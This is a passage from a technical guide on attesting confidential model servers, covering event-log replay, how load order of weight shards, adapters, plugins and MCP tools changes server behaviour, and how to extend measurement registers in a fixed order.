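Some operators have no published reference value and may record whatever the register holds after the first start. If someone altered the weights before then, the value for the altered weights becomes the reference, and a later start with the genuine weights fails. Recording a value also doesn't stop the extension order from varying, so restarts with genuine weights will still fail when the order changes. If the operator responds to each failure by recording the new value, the check no longer detects altered weights.

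Recording is easier to justify for parts that rarely change. systemd-pcrlock can generate its description of the firmware from the current boot's log, after confirming that the log matches the registers. The manual advises doing this only if the vendor supplies no data in advance, and the description goes out of date with each firmware update. The manual's advice on recording the firmware's configuration is more cautious, because some machines measure processor voltages and temperatures, which differ between boots regardless of extension order.

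### Leaving the register out of the policy

The last way to stop the rejections is to ignore the register that varies. Providers sometimes do this on a smaller scale by leaving out a single measurement. Google Cloud, for example, doesn't measure the complete firmware file into PCR 0, so that firmware changes unrelated to security don't disrupt verification. The drawback is that PCR 0 no longer identifies the exact firmware.

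Ignoring the whole register leaves a larger security gap. Linux can protect files against tampering while the system is off, using a keyed checksum over each file's metadata. In *Simple RA Protocol*, a presentation on IMA, Sassu (2018) points out that the TPM seals the key for these checksums without tying it to the running operating system, because PCR 10 is unpredictable. The key still works when someone has turned off the protection for the system's trusted programs, so a valid checksum doesn't show that a trusted program wrote the file.

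A model server has the same weakness if its key policy covers only the boot registers, because KMS would then release the key for patient records no matter which weights the server had loaded. The boot registers are enough only if they also cover a program that checks each shard against an approved list and stops if one doesn't match.

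## When load order changes what the system does

A verifier can ignore the order of extensions only if every order leaves the server in the same working state. The verifier can test this for two artifacts, X and Y, by comparing the state after loading X and then Y with the state after loading Y and then X. The working state is everything that can affect the server's answers, including the weights in memory, the code that will run, the tools the model can call and the fixed text in its prompt.

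Write X(s) for the state that results from loading X on a server in state s. The pair passes if

Y(X(s)) = X(Y(s))

for every state s the server could be in at that point. If all pairs pass, then all orders of the whole set give the same result, because repeatedly swapping neighbours can turn any order into any other. Thirty shards have only 435 pairs to test, far fewer than their possible orders. The test has to cover every state because two plugins may pass on an empty server and fail after a third has changed a setting they both use.

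Skipping this test can give an attacker some control over what the system does. The host of a confidential virtual machine usually supplies its disk and network, so the host can delay a file. If the verifier accepts any order for artifacts that fail the test, the host can choose between two behaviours without changing any file, and every digest in the event log will still be approved.

### Weight shards and duplicate names

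Load order doesn't change the loaded model if each tensor name occurs in exactly one file, because each shard then fills a different part of the model. The `weight_map` entry in the model's index lists which file holds each tensor. In a six-shard example from Hugging Face, `model.embed_tokens.weight` is in the first file and `lm_head.weight`, the layer that scores possible next words, is in the sixth.

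vLLM has an option that relies on shard order being harmless. It shuffles the list of shards differently for each GPU process, using the process's number as the random seed.

Suppose shards 1 and 3 both contain a tensor called `lm_head.weight`, but with different values. vLLM's default method overwrites the parameter's previous value with each tensor it loads, so the model keeps the last copy. The standard loader sorts the files and would always end with the copy from shard 3. The multi-threaded loader would end with the copy from whichever shard it handled last, which could change from one start to the next. With shuffling turned on, two GPUs that each hold half of the layer could take their halves from different shards, and the model would run with a layer that neither file contains.

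Hugging Face's Transformers library chooses between tensors with the same name before it reads their data. According to *Transformers Compendium* (2026), a set of working notes on the library, Transformers opens the files and enters every tensor in one dictionary under its name. A repeated name replaces the earlier entry, so the order in which the library opens the files determines which tensor it loads. The parallel reads that follow can't change this.

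The index doesn't prevent duplicate tensors from loading. It should list only one file for `lm_head.weight`, but vLLM uses the index to choose files and then goes through the tensors in each one. A stray copy in shard 3 would load even if the index assigned that name to shard 1.

Tensors with different names can also load into the same parameter. Some compressed models store scales, numbers that convert compressed values back to their original range. vLLM renames an older kind of scale, `kv_scale`, to `k_scale`, and loads newer `k_scale` entries into the same place. If a model's files contained both for one layer, the second to load would overwrite the first. The full condition is therefore that each parameter in the running model receives exactly one tensor.

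A publisher can check this once by reading the list of names at the start of each safetensors file and applying the loader's renaming rules. The result holds for any server that uses the same loader and loads files with the same digests.

The older .bin files need more care because they use Python's pickle format. Hugging Face describes this format as insecure because opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it. A shard that runs code can do anything a plugin can, including changing how later shards load. vLLM opens these files in a PyTorch mode that is meant to accept only weights.

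### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, for example to suit it to medical questions. Many adapters are low-rank updates, which store a large matrix of changes as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full update would have about 16.8 million numbers, while two matrices of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have only 131,072 in total.

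If W is the original weight matrix and adapters X and Y store their updates as B_X A_X and B_Y A_Y, applying both gives:

W + B_X A_X + B_Y A_Y

In exact arithmetic, independent low-rank updates give the same result in any order because they are added together. The base model and an adapter can't be loaded in either order, however, because the parts of the model an adapter will fill must exist before the loader can fill them, as Hugging Face notes.

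Order can also matter if the server merges each adapter into compressed weights. Compression of this kind, called quantization, rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values. One 4-bit format allows only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Suppose a weight is 4, X adds 0.9 and Y subtracts 0.9, and the server rounds after each merge:

X first: 4 + 0.9 = 4.9, which rounds to 4, then 4 − 0.9 = 3.1, which rounds to 3
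Y first: 4 − 0.9 = 3.1, which rounds to 3, then 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, which rounds to 4

Depending on load order, the same two adapters leave the weight at 3 or 4. Adding both updates first and rounding once gives 4 in either order. Transformers similarly keeps the conversion steps for each tensor in an ordered list with quantization last, so the order in which tensors arrive doesn't affect when the rounding happens.

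Even without quantization, computers round the results of additions, so merging in a different order can change the last digits of some weights. A verifier that requires identical weights must count this as a failure. One that tolerates small differences needs evidence that they are harmless, such as tests of the model's answers.

Load order has a more obvious effect when adapters replace weights. If adapter X replaces a weight of 10 with 20 and adapter Y adds 3, the result is 23 when X loads first and 20 when Y loads first. If both adapters replace the same weight, the value from the one loaded last remains.

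### Plugins that run code

Python runs a plugin's code when the server imports it, and that code can change the server. Suppose plugin X replaces the function that splits text into tokens, the units a model reads, while plugin Y saves its own reference to that function when it loads. Y uses the replacement if X loads first and the original if Y loads first. The log contains the same two digests in both cases.

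Sometimes the effect does show up in the digests. X might add a directory to Python's library search path, so that Y loads a different version of a library. If the server measures libraries as they load, the log will contain that version's digest.

A model's repository can include its own code, which Transformers will run if the operator sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face advises loading such a model from a specific revision, in case someone changes the code later. Pinning the revision keeps the code the same but doesn't control when it runs relative to other plugins.

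A plugin in the same process as the measuring program could also replace the function that computes digests, so any later digests are only as trustworthy as the plugin. An operator can reduce this risk by measuring everything else first or by having a separate, better-protected process do the measuring.

### Agent tools with the same name

An agent's tools often come from several servers, and two of these may offer tools with the same name. The Model Context Protocol specification requires names to be unique only within a single server. It gives `search` as an example of a shared name and recommends adding a prefix to tell the tools apart. It also warns against using a server's self-reported name as the prefix, since two servers may report the same one.

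If one `search` tool looks through patient records on the clinic's own network and the other sends its query to a public search engine, a clash could make the system use the wrong one and send a patient's name outside the clinic.

Programs resolve such clashes in different ways. FastMCP, a Python library for building tool servers, gives priority to the server that the program attached most recently (*Composing Servers*). rs-fast-mcp, which implements the protocol in Rust, lets the developer choose. Stacklok's product adds prefixes by default but can follow a fixed list of priorities instead (*tool aggregation*). On OpenAI's developer forum, one user who tested OpenAI's interface reported that it only ever called the tool from the first server in the request, and asked OpenAI to confirm this (*How response api dealing with two mcp with different server_label*).

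| Software and setting | Treatment of a repeated name | Result if server A comes before B |
|---|---|---|
| FastMCP | The latest server takes precedence | B's tool |
| rs-fast-mcp, default | Overwrites the old tool and logs a warning | B's tool |
| rs-fast-mcp, "ignore" | Discards the new tool | A's tool |
| rs-fast-mcp, "error" | Returns an error and keeps the old tool | A's tool |
| OpenAI's interface, in one user's test | Calls only the first server's tool | A's tool |
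| Stacklok, default | Adds a prefix to every name | Both tools |
| Stacklok, priority list | Drops the tool from the lower-ranked server | Depends on the list |

The order of the servers is therefore not enough for a verifier to determine which tool the model will call. The verifier also needs information about the software and its settings.

FastMCP's documentation gives delays of 300 to 400 milliseconds for remote servers, compared with 1 or 2 for local tools. If a program attached each server as soon as it answered, the remote ones would usually come last, and under FastMCP's rule their tools would replace local tools of the same name.

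Prefixes prevent most of these clashes, but not all. Tool servers can also offer resources, which are documents or data with an identifier. FastMCP leaves some of these identifiers, such as `urn:example:config`, unchanged even when the developer has set a prefix. If two servers offer the same identifier, the result again depends on the order the library checks them in.

### Prompts and tool descriptions

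A model's prompt often combines text from several sources, such as the operator's instructions, a plugin's additions and the tool descriptions. If the program joins them in load order, a different order gives the model a different prompt, even if every tool name is unique. For example, one plugin might add "never include a patient's name" while another adds "fill in every field of this form", where one of the fields is a name. The order of these instructions may affect how the model resolves the conflict.

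Prompts therefore fail the test whenever the order of their fragments can change. The new order will often make no difference to the answers, but nobody can tell that from the fragments' digests.

In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced that lists from servers would have a deterministic order. Its reason was cost rather than security. Model servers can reuse their work on the beginning of a prompt for the next request, but only if the text is the same. The specification says only that a server "should" return its tools in the same order while the set of tools is unchanged. It doesn't set an order between servers, so a program that joins lists from six servers as they arrive will still produce a varying prompt, even if each list has a fixed order.

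### Extension order and order of effect

An event log records the order of extensions, not the order in which the artifacts took effect, and a parallel loader can make the two differ. Suppose two workers each load a plugin that provides a `search` tool, and the latest registration wins:

1. Worker 1 extends the register with X's digest and starts X, which has to log in to a database.
2. Worker 2 extends the register with Y's digest and starts Y, which registers its tool immediately.
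3. X finishes logging in and registers its own tool, which replaces Y's.

The log lists X and then Y. A verifier that applies the rule that the latest tool takes precedence would conclude that the model calls Y's tool, but it calls X's. The log is complete and accurate, and replaying it gives the quoted register value, so the verifier has no sign of the error. It is hard to keep the log in the order that plugins take effect, because safe loading requires measuring a plugin before running it, and the plugin can take effect at any time after that.

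The same thing can happen with a duplicate tensor in vLLM's multi-threaded loader, where workers read the shards and the main program copies the tensors into the model. If the workers extended the register, one worker could extend it first but hand over its shard second. Its copy of the tensor would then overwrite the other copy, even though the log listed its shard first.

An operator can make the two orders agree by having each artifact extend the register and take effect before the next one does either. Workers can still read and hash files in parallel, so this adds little loading time for large files. Plugins that are slow to start would have to start one at a time.

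### A rule for each class of artifact

The verifier can treat artifacts that pass the swap test as a set, checking which digests are present and how often, but not their order. Artifacts that fail need either a fixed sequence or a record of the resolved result, such as the final table of tools. If nobody has run the test, a fixed sequence is safer because ignoring an order that matters can let through a server that behaves differently, although enforcing a harmless order makes the verifier reject honest servers.

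| Artifact | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weight shards | A set, if each parameter receives exactly one tensor and the files cannot run code |
| Independent low-rank adapters | A set, if the verifier accepts small rounding differences or the server adds them in a fixed order |
| Adapters that replace weights, or that the server merges and rounds one by one | A sequence, or the merged weights |
| Plugins that run code on import | A sequence, loaded one at a time |
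| Agent tools | The final tool table |
| Prompt fragments and tool descriptions | The assembled prompt |

When the artifacts form a sequence, the loader must apply them in the recorded order. That order also needs protection. If the loader sorts by file name, anyone who can rename boot add-ons can reorder them. A hash that ignores order can capture each artifact's position only if each record includes its index.

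It is simplest to merge weights in advance. The operator applies the adapters once, publishes the result as ordinary shards, and can then treat those shards as an unordered set.

After resolving all the tool names, the program builds a table listing each tool's name, description and input format, along with the server that will answer calls to it. It sorts the rows by name, hashes the table and extends the register with the digest. The event log should include the table itself so that a verifier can see which tool the name `search` refers to. For a prompt, the program hashes the exact text it will send to the model, except for the user's message, which changes with every request.

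These records can go out of date. FastMCP shows a tool to the model as soon as a developer adds it to an attached server, and the Model Context Protocol allows tool lists to change. The program therefore has to measure each new table before the model uses it, and the new prompt too if its text has changed. It should also keep measuring the code of local tools, because that code can change while the tool's row in the table stays the same. For a remote tool, the table shows only which server will answer, so the verifier would need separate evidence from that server about the code it runs.

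## Replaying the event log and judging its entries

A verifier that can't predict a register's final value can still replay the event log, compare the result with the quoted value and then judge each entry. This lets it accept the same shards in any order, which sealing can't do because it can't use a log.

The Internet Engineering Task Force describes the method in RFC 9683, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, which covers checking routers and similar equipment. Where the final register values are unpredictable, the RFC requires the verifier to have enough information to reconstruct them from the log.

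### The procedure

In pseudocode, the verifier does this:

```
appraise(quote, log, nonce, policy):
    if the quote's signature or certificates are invalid: reject
    if quote.nonce != nonce: reject
    if quote.boot_registers are not approved: reject

    r = start value of the register
    for each entry in log:
        r = H(r || entry.digest)
    if r != quote.shard_register: reject

    return judge(log, policy)
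```

The nonce is the client's fresh random number, and the boot registers identify the program that measured the shards. The verifier judges the entries only after all these checks and the replay succeed, because until then anyone could have written the log.

The IETF document lists much the same checks and advises against trusting a device that fails any of them. It also treats evidence as stale if too much time passes between the verifier's request and the result. The verifier may skip the log if the quoted value is already known to be good, so it could store the value for the usual loading order and replay the log only when it receives a different value.

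Suppose the toy server loads B, A and C in that order. Its register goes from 0 to 45, then 51, then 24. Replaying the log B, A, C also gives 24, and all three digests are approved, so the verifier accepts the server even though the publisher's order gives 58. The table adds four cases, in which a rogue shard has the digest 60.

| Server measured | Log lists | Quoted value | Replayed value | Verdict |
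|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | B, A, C | 24 | 24 | Accept |
| B, A, C | B, C | 24 | 6 | Reject, replay fails |
| B, A, rogue | B, A, C | 11 | 24 | Reject, replay fails |
| B, A, rogue | B, A, rogue | 11 | 11 | Reject, 60 is not approved |
| B, A, C, but also loaded the rogue shard unmeasured | B, A, C | 24 | 24 | Accept, wrongly |

If an attacker loads the rogue shard in C's place, a log that lists C fails the replay, and one that lists the rogue shard fails the policy. Rearranging the approved digests doesn't help either, because none of their six orders gives 11.

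### Why a replayed log is trustworthy

An attacker can edit the unprotected log, but to deceive the verifier he needs a false log that replays to the quoted value. If the false log is as long as the true one, this requires a hash collision, as it would for two orders of the same shards to produce the same value. If one log is longer, the longer one could instead contain an input that hashes to the register's all-zero start value. Nobody knows how to find a collision or such an input for SHA-384.

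This argument covers the digests but not necessarily the descriptions beside them. If the server extends the register with a file's digest alone, an attacker can change the file name in the log without affecting the replay, so the verifier must judge the digest and treat the name as a hint. Some systems instead extend the register with a hash of the file's name and digest together. The verifier can then rely on the name too, but only if it recomputes that hash from the name and digest in the log.

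Replay also requires every entry for the register, including those the policy ignores. The IETF document therefore suggests keeping rare, important events apart from frequent, routine ones. On a TDX server, where RTMR[3] may be the only register left for applications, shard entries will often have to share it with other events.

Replay can't detect the failure in the last row of the table, because the loader never measured the rogue shard. Only checking the boot registers helps here, since it lets the verifier determine whether the loading program is one that measures everything it loads.

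An attacker can also change a good file after the program measures it but before it is loaded. Rowe proves that if a system measures its lower layers before the layers above them, an attacker can escape detection only by corrupting something the target depends on shortly after it is measured, or by corrupting a component deeper in the system. For a model server, that could mean swapping a shard between hashing and loading, or breaking into the kernel.

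### A policy for a set of shards

Once the log has passed the replay, the verifier needs a precise rule for its entries. For artifacts that can load in any order, the policy has four parts:

1. Each required digest appears exactly once.
2. No other digest appears, apart from an end marker.
3. Where order affects what the system does, the entries are in the right order.
4. The end marker appears once, as the last entry.

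The end marker is an agreed digest, such as the hash of the words "model loaded", with which the loader extends the register when it has finished. The `judge` function can enforce the whole policy in a few lines:

```
judge(log, required, before, marker):
    if log is empty or its last digest != marker: reject
    digests = all digests in log except the last
    if sorted(digests) != sorted(required): reject
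    for each pair (x, y) in before:
        if y comes before x in digests: reject
    accept
```

Comparing sorted lists catches missing, repeated and unlisted digests in one step. It also handles two byte-identical shards, because their shared digest appears twice in both lists.

A verifier that checks only that every entry in the log is approved, without requiring any entry to be present, would accept a server that skipped a plugin for removing patients' names from saved conversations. It would even accept an empty log, which replays to the start value of a register that nobody has extended.

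The ban on repeats matters for adapters because applying an adapter twice doubles its update. Loading the same weight shard twice usually overwrites the weights with identical values, so a policy for shards could allow it. If eight GPU processes each measure every shard, the policy should require each digest eight times.

Without the ban on unlisted digests, a server could load B, A and C and then the rogue shard. Its register would hold 31, the log would replay correctly, and all three required digests would appear in the log. But the rogue shard might contain a second copy of a tensor that overwrites the approved one. Order constraints prevent a different kind of substitution, for example by requiring a server to load a base model's weights before an adapter that replaces some of them.

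A verifier can also receive a quote taken halfway through loading. After B and A are loaded, the toy register and the replayed log both give 51. The verifier can still detect that loading is incomplete because C is missing from the list of required digests. It can't do this if some artifacts are optional, because a server that has loaded two of five optional plugins looks the same whether it has finished or is about to load a third.

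Even if the log contains every expected shard, the server may not have finished loading. It could send a quote right after loading B, A and C, when its register holds 24, and load the rogue shard a second later. If the marker's digest is 5, an honest server's register holds 77 (3 × 24 + 5) once loading has finished, so the verifier can tell that a quote showing 24 was taken too early.

The marker is only as reliable as the program that adds it, because any software with access to the register can extend the register with the same digest. The loader must also not load anything else after adding the marker. If it has to add a plugin later, it should measure the plugin and add a new marker, and clients should request a new quote.

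If the serving program crashes and restarts inside the same virtual machine, the register keeps its old value and the log gains a second round of shards. A policy that allows each digest only once would then reject the server until someone rebuilt the machine. If the log marks the start of each round as well as the end, the verifier can apply the policy to each round separately and reject any unlisted digest in an unfinished round.

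systemd uses similar markers for the startup of a whole computer. According to the systemd manual, it extends PCR 11 with fixed words at set points, including "sysinit" once the basic system is running and "ready" shortly before users may log in.

### Keeping the log and the register in step

The log must list the digests in the order in which they entered the register. This is easy with one worker, but two workers can break it because each has to do two things, extend the register and append an entry to the log. For example:

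1. Worker 1 extends the register with A, which gives 17.
2. Worker 2 extends it with B, which gives 96.
3. Worker 2 appends B to the log.
4. Worker 1 appends A to the log.

If C follows normally, the register ends at 58. The log lists B, A, C, and replaying it gives 24, so the verifier rejects an honest server.

A verifier could try to repair the log by swapping neighbouring entries until the replay matches, and a match would still be sound evidence. A log of 400 entries allows 399 single swaps but about 79,000 ways to make two separate swaps, so this works only if such races are rare.

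It is better to put both operations under one lock, which a worker takes only after hashing its shard. If each GPU has its own process, the lock has to cover all the processes, not only the threads within one.

Linux's IMA handles this inside the kernel. According to the IMA documentation, the kernel appends each entry to the log and then extends the register, and no other measurement can come between the two steps. The entries are therefore always in the right order, and the log never lacks an entry that the register includes.

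The event log can have entries that the quote doesn't cover, because a program can request a quote at any time. The kernel may have appended an entry but not yet extended the register, or it may have measured more files after the quote but before the log was read. According to the documentation, verifiers should replay the log until the value matches the quote and then discard the remaining entries, which don't count as a failure.

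On the toy register, a quote might contain 51 while the log lists B, A and C. Replaying the log gives 45 after B and 51 after A, so the verifier keeps those two entries and discards C. It must apply the policy only to the entries it kept. If it judged the whole log, an attacker could get a quote after loading B and A, write C into the log and load the rogue shard instead of C.

Reading the register separately doesn't help, because its value may change between the reading and the quote. A server that repeats both until they match may time out, especially early on, when the kernel is measuring many files.

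IMA also logs a special entry when it can't measure a file reliably, such as when one program has the file open for writing while another reads it. The log shows a digest of all zeros, but the kernel extends the register with all ones, so a verifier that replays the zeros gets the wrong value. A server that starts loading a shard before its download has finished could produce such an entry, and the verifier would have no usable digest for that shard.

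systemd uses a file lock for its own log, which is an ordinary file. A program that records a measurement holds an exclusive lock while it extends the register and updates the file. A program that requests a quote with a matching log holds a shared lock while it collects both, which blocks new measurements until it has finished, so the verifier receives no extra entries. The lock restrains only programs that use it, so a plugin that extends the register directly can still make the log useless.

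A program can also crash between extending the register and appending to the log. If it extended the register first, the log lacks an entry and later replays will fail. If it appended first, the log has an entry that never reached the register, and replays will fail once other measurements follow. On TDX, software can read the register's current value, so a restarted program can replay its log and correct the last entry before measuring anything else.

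### Runtime logs in dstack

dstack is open-source software from Phala Network that runs applications in TDX virtual machines. Each application consists of containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026) lists ten events that dstack records in RTMR[3] at startup:

| Event | What it records |
|---|---|
| `system-preparing` | A marker with no content |
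| `app-id` | The application's identifier |
| `compose-hash` | The digest of the configuration file that describes the containers |
| `instance-id` | The identifier of this copy of the application |
| `boot-mr-done` | A marker with no content |
| `mr-kms` | The measurement of the key service that the machine connected to |
| `os-image-hash` | The digest of the operating system image |
| `key-provider` | The type and identity of the key service |
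| `storage-fs` | The type of filesystem |
| `system-ready` | A marker with no content |

The order of events is fixed, but the final value can still vary between starts because the machine tries several key services and `mr-kms` records the measurement of whichever one it reaches. A verifier therefore has to replay all ten events and then check the relevant fields, such as `compose-hash`. Phala now also offers a separate 48-byte field in the quote that identifies the application without a log, but this field doesn't record the startup.

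dstack calculates each event's digest from a fixed number, the event's name and its content, so a verifier that recomputes the digests can rely on both. Phala's *Verify your application* describes a slightly different replay, which uses the digests already in the log. A verifier that follows it must also confirm that each event's content produces its digest, or an attacker could leave the digests alone and change the content. The page mentions only three of the ten events, and replaying just those three would give the wrong value. It also notes that dstack's developer kit doesn't yet export a replay function for outside verifiers and points them to Phala's other tools.

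The `system-ready` marker comes too early to cover a model's weights. zkSecurity (2025), which audited dstack, found that the software records this event after preparing the encrypted disk and before starting the containers. However, applications can add their own events to RTMR[3], so an inference program could record each shard and finish with its own marker.

dstack can put the quote and the log inside the certificate that the server presents when a client connects. The client checks the certificate's signatures and Intel's signature on the quote, then replays the log for all four RTMRs. Finally, it confirms that the quote contains the certificate's public key, which prevents an attacker from attaching an old quote to his own key. The quote covers only events from before the server created the certificate, so a server that records its shards should create the certificate after the last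 one.

Phala's guide to confidential AI inference describes a way to avoid shard events. The quote includes a hash covering the inference program's image and startup settings, and the program downloads the model and verifies its checksum. The verifier then relies on the program to reject altered weights.

### Confidential Containers and the Canonical Event Log

Confidential Containers, another open-source project, gives programs a general way to record events. According to *Runtime Attestation*, a page in its documentation, a program can ask the project's Attestation Agent to measure any data it chooses, if the hardware supports it. The agent keeps an event log and sends it to Trustee, the project's verification service, which compares it with the hardware evidence. The operator must enable the feature both on the kernel command line and in the agent's configuration.

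Confidential Containers created its own event log format because the existing log for confidential virtual machines mainly covers startup, according to the project's *Specification for Attestation Agent Event Log*. The project warns that parts of the format may still change or be removed.

The main attempt at a common format is the Canonical Event Log (CEL) from the Trusted Computing Group, which published version 1.1 in October 2025. CEL defines what a log record contains and offers three ways to encode it, including JSON. It can also wrap records from existing logs, including those of PC firmware and IMA, so a verifier can process them together. The IETF document requires CEL for logs from Linux-based network devices.

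Each kind of CEL content has its own rule for which bytes the software hashes. Cedric Xing, an Intel engineer, objected on a Linux mailing list that a verifier must therefore know every kind of content in a log to check its integrity. He said a standard CEL verifier could never check systemd's log, for example. A verifier could still replay the digests in such a log, but it couldn't confirm that an unfamiliar entry's text matched its digest. Xing (2024) later asked the kernel developers to consider a format he had written up for Confidential Containers, which he believed conformed to CEL and was general enough for the kernel.

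Small differences between log formats can also cause problems. systemd's log follows the JSON version of CEL but omits the record numbers. A CEL library for Go, documented on pkg.go.dev, adds one to a TDX register's number when it writes an entry, so events for RTMR[3] carry the register number 4. dstack's log uses 3 for the same register, so a verifier written for one of these two numbering schemes would select the wrong entries from a log that uses the other.

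### What log-based checks cost

At 150 bytes an entry, a log of 400 shards takes up about 60 kilobytes, and replaying it takes 400 short hash calculations. An IMA log with 100,000 entries would take up about 15 megabytes, which is a lot to send for every check. The IMA documentation recommends incremental checks, in which the verifier remembers the last value it verified and requests only newer entries. On the toy register, a verifier that had already accepted B and A would start from 51, add C and get 24. The verifier also has to remember which digests it has seen, and it must start again from zero after a reboot.

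A verifier that replays the log is harder to build than one that compares two values. docs.rs' *atlas-rs 0.2.0*, the documentation for a Rust library that checks dstack servers, lists seven steps, including fetching and verifying the quote, tying the server's certificate to the log, replaying the registers, and checking the startup software, the application's configuration and the operating system image. A mistake in any step can let a bad server through, and the verifier has to change whenever the log format does.

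Logs also disclose information. IMA records the full path the kernel used to open each file, and a path can contain a customer's name or the name of an unreleased model. A server can't simply remove the paths, because in IMA's current formats the digest that enters the register covers the path as well as the file. A list of software versions also helps attackers look for known vulnerabilities, according to the IETF document. An operator who writes the measuring code can leave names out, but anyone can hash a published model and recognise its digests in the log.

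A verification service can take over this work and keep the log private, giving clients only the result. Clients then have to trust the service to apply the right policy. Intel runs a service that replays the log and returns an error if the result doesn't match the register. Otherwise, it applies the customer's policy to the entries. A sample policy from Intel passes if any entry for PCR 7 shows that Secure Boot is on. Looking for one matching entry is reasonable for a single setting, but a shard policy written the same way would accept any number of additional files.

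Some designs give the service more authority. In Mao and Chang's *PDRIMA* (2025), a system for small Arm devices, the verifier holds no reference digests and accepts the verdict of a trusted third party. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for serving language models, requires this third party to be independent of the company that runs the model. The service checks the server's processor and GPU and signs a token, which a gateway stores and gives to clients so they don't have to wait for a new check. A stored token can't cover anything the server loads after the check, so an operator who records shards or plugins at run time would need a new token after each change.

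## Extending digests in a fixed order

A server can load shards in parallel and still produce the same register value every time if it separates hashing from extending. Several workers read and hash the shards, finishing in any order, and pass the digests to a single writer. The writer extends the register in a fixed order, such as by file name, regardless of which digests arrive first. A verifier can then compare the final value with one reference value, and operators can again use sealing and key services that require an exact match.

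### Waiting for every digest or only for the next one

The simplest writer uses a barrier, which means that it does nothing until it has every digest:

```
names = files in canonical order
digests = hash all files in parallel and wait for the last
for name in names:
    extend(register, digests[name])
    append(log, name, digests[name])
```

Alternatively, the writer can keep a buffer of digests that arrive early and extend the register as soon as the next digest in order is ready:

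```
names = files in canonical order
next = 0
waiting = {}
for each (name, digest) that a worker returns:
    waiting[name] = digest
    while next < length(names) and names[next] is in waiting:
        extend(register, waiting[names[next]])
        append(log, names[next], waiting[names[next]])
        next = next + 1
```

Suppose the toy shards finish in the order C, A, B. With a barrier, the register stays at 0 until B arrives and then goes through 17, 96 and 58. With a buffer, the writer holds C, extends the register with A as soon as A arrives, then with B and C once B arrives. The register goes through the same values at different times. It ends on 58 for all six finishing orders.

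The buffer holds only digests, so it takes up very little memory. The workers never have to wait for space in it, even if the first shard stalls until all the others have finished. If a shard can't be read, the loader should retry it and abort startup if that fails, because skipping the shard would produce a register value that looks like tampering.

Because one writer updates both the register and the log, the log always matches the sequence of extensions. If each GPU has its own process, all the processes must send their digests to the same writer. When several processes hash the same shard, the writer can check that their digests match and extend the register once. If the digests differ, the file changed between reads, and the writer should stop the load.

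The final value stays fixed only if no other software extends the same register at an unpredictable moment. A restart inside the same virtual machine also changes it, because the toy register would continue from 58 and end the second load on 8. The publisher can calculate that value too, but would need to publish a separate value for each restart the verifier accepts.

### The cost of hashing and the cost of extending

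Loading the shards one at a time would also fix the order, but it would slow down hashing, the most time-consuming step. In tests of *snaproot* (2026), a tool for checking files, SHA-256 ran at about 0.8 gigabytes a second on a processor with special instructions for hashing. At that speed, a five-gigabyte shard would take about 6 seconds. *Modelstamp* (2026), which checks model files before a program opens them, reached only 307 to 312 mebibytes a second in its tests. SHA-384 will run at a different speed, depending on the processor.

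An extension is far shorter because it hashes only the old register value and one digest. *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) gives 9 milliseconds for a hardware TPM and 1.5 milliseconds for a prototype that uses a cryptographic card in another machine. For a two-terabyte model in 400 shards, these figures give the following times:

| Work | One worker | Eight workers, one writer |
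|---|---|---|
| Hashing at 0.8 gigabytes a second per worker | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 400 extensions on the hardware TPM | 3.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 400 extensions on the remote card | 0.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

The five-minute figure holds only if storage can deliver 6.4 gigabytes a second. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that hashing a model of nearly one terabyte on a CPU could take tens of minutes, partly because hashing is sequential. Sharding avoids part of that problem because a separate processor core can hash each shard.

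Any scheme that measures whole files has to hash them, including one that replays a log. Extending the digests in order adds only a short wait. With a barrier on the hardware TPM, all 3.6 seconds of extensions come after the last shard is hashed. With a buffer, most of the extensions happen while the workers are still hashing, provided the workers take shards from the queue in canonical order. A stalled first shard removes this advantage, because all the later extensions have to wait for it.

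### Choosing a sorting key

The publisher and the server must sort the files exactly the same way, and "by name" is not precise enough. A workable rule is to take each file's path relative to the model's directory, write it in one normalized form and compare the paths byte by byte.

Sorting by absolute path can give different orders on different servers when the files come from more than one directory. If the base model is in `/data/base` on one server and `/srv/base` on another, and both keep their adapters in `/opt/adapters`, the adapters would come after the model on the first server and before it on the second. Giving each directory a fixed label avoids this. Normalizing a path means using one kind of slash, removing parts such as `./`, and choosing one Unicode form, because "é" can be either a single character or an "e" followed by an accent.

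Byte order matters because alphabetical order depends on a computer's language settings, called its locale. In byte order, `Zeta.safetensors` comes before `alpha.safetensors` because unaccented capital letters have lower codes than lowercase ones. In many locales, `alpha` comes first. Linux developers also run into this with ordinary lists. A comment in openSUSE's *sort files.experimental* includes a request for maintainers to sort a list of packaged files with `LC_ALL=C`, which selects byte order.

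Two programs that sort by byte order can still order files differently when a model contains subdirectories. Suppose a model has a file `lora-2.bin` and a directory `lora` containing `weights.bin`. A program that compares complete paths puts `lora-2.bin` first, because a hyphen has a lower code than a slash. A program that sorts each directory and then enters its subdirectories visits `lora` first, because `lora` is a prefix of `lora-2.bin`.

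Numbered names can also cause mistakes, because byte order puts `part-10` before `part-2`, while some programs sort numbers by size. Either rule works for weight shards if everyone uses the same one, but byte order would be wrong for adapters that the server must apply in numerical order. Zero padding solves both problems, since `part-02` comes before `part-10` under either rule. systemd similarly uses a three-digit number to begin the names of files that describe expected boot measurements, as in `750-enter-initrd.pcrlock`.

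If two different paths lead to identical files, the writer should still extend the register with both digests. If the same relative path appears twice, perhaps because two directories have the same label, the loader should stop. Otherwise it might measure one of the files and load the other.

The writer could also sort by digest instead of name. This requires no rules about paths, and the final value depends only on the files' contents. However, the writer can't identify the lowest digest until it has them all, so it must use a barrier.

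| | Sorting by name | Sorting by digest |
|---|---|---|
| First extension | When the first file in the list is ready | When every file is ready |
| Renaming a file | Changes the value if the file moves in the order | Has no effect |
| Swapping the names of two different files | Changes the value | Has no effect |
| Updating a file | The file keeps its place | The file may move |

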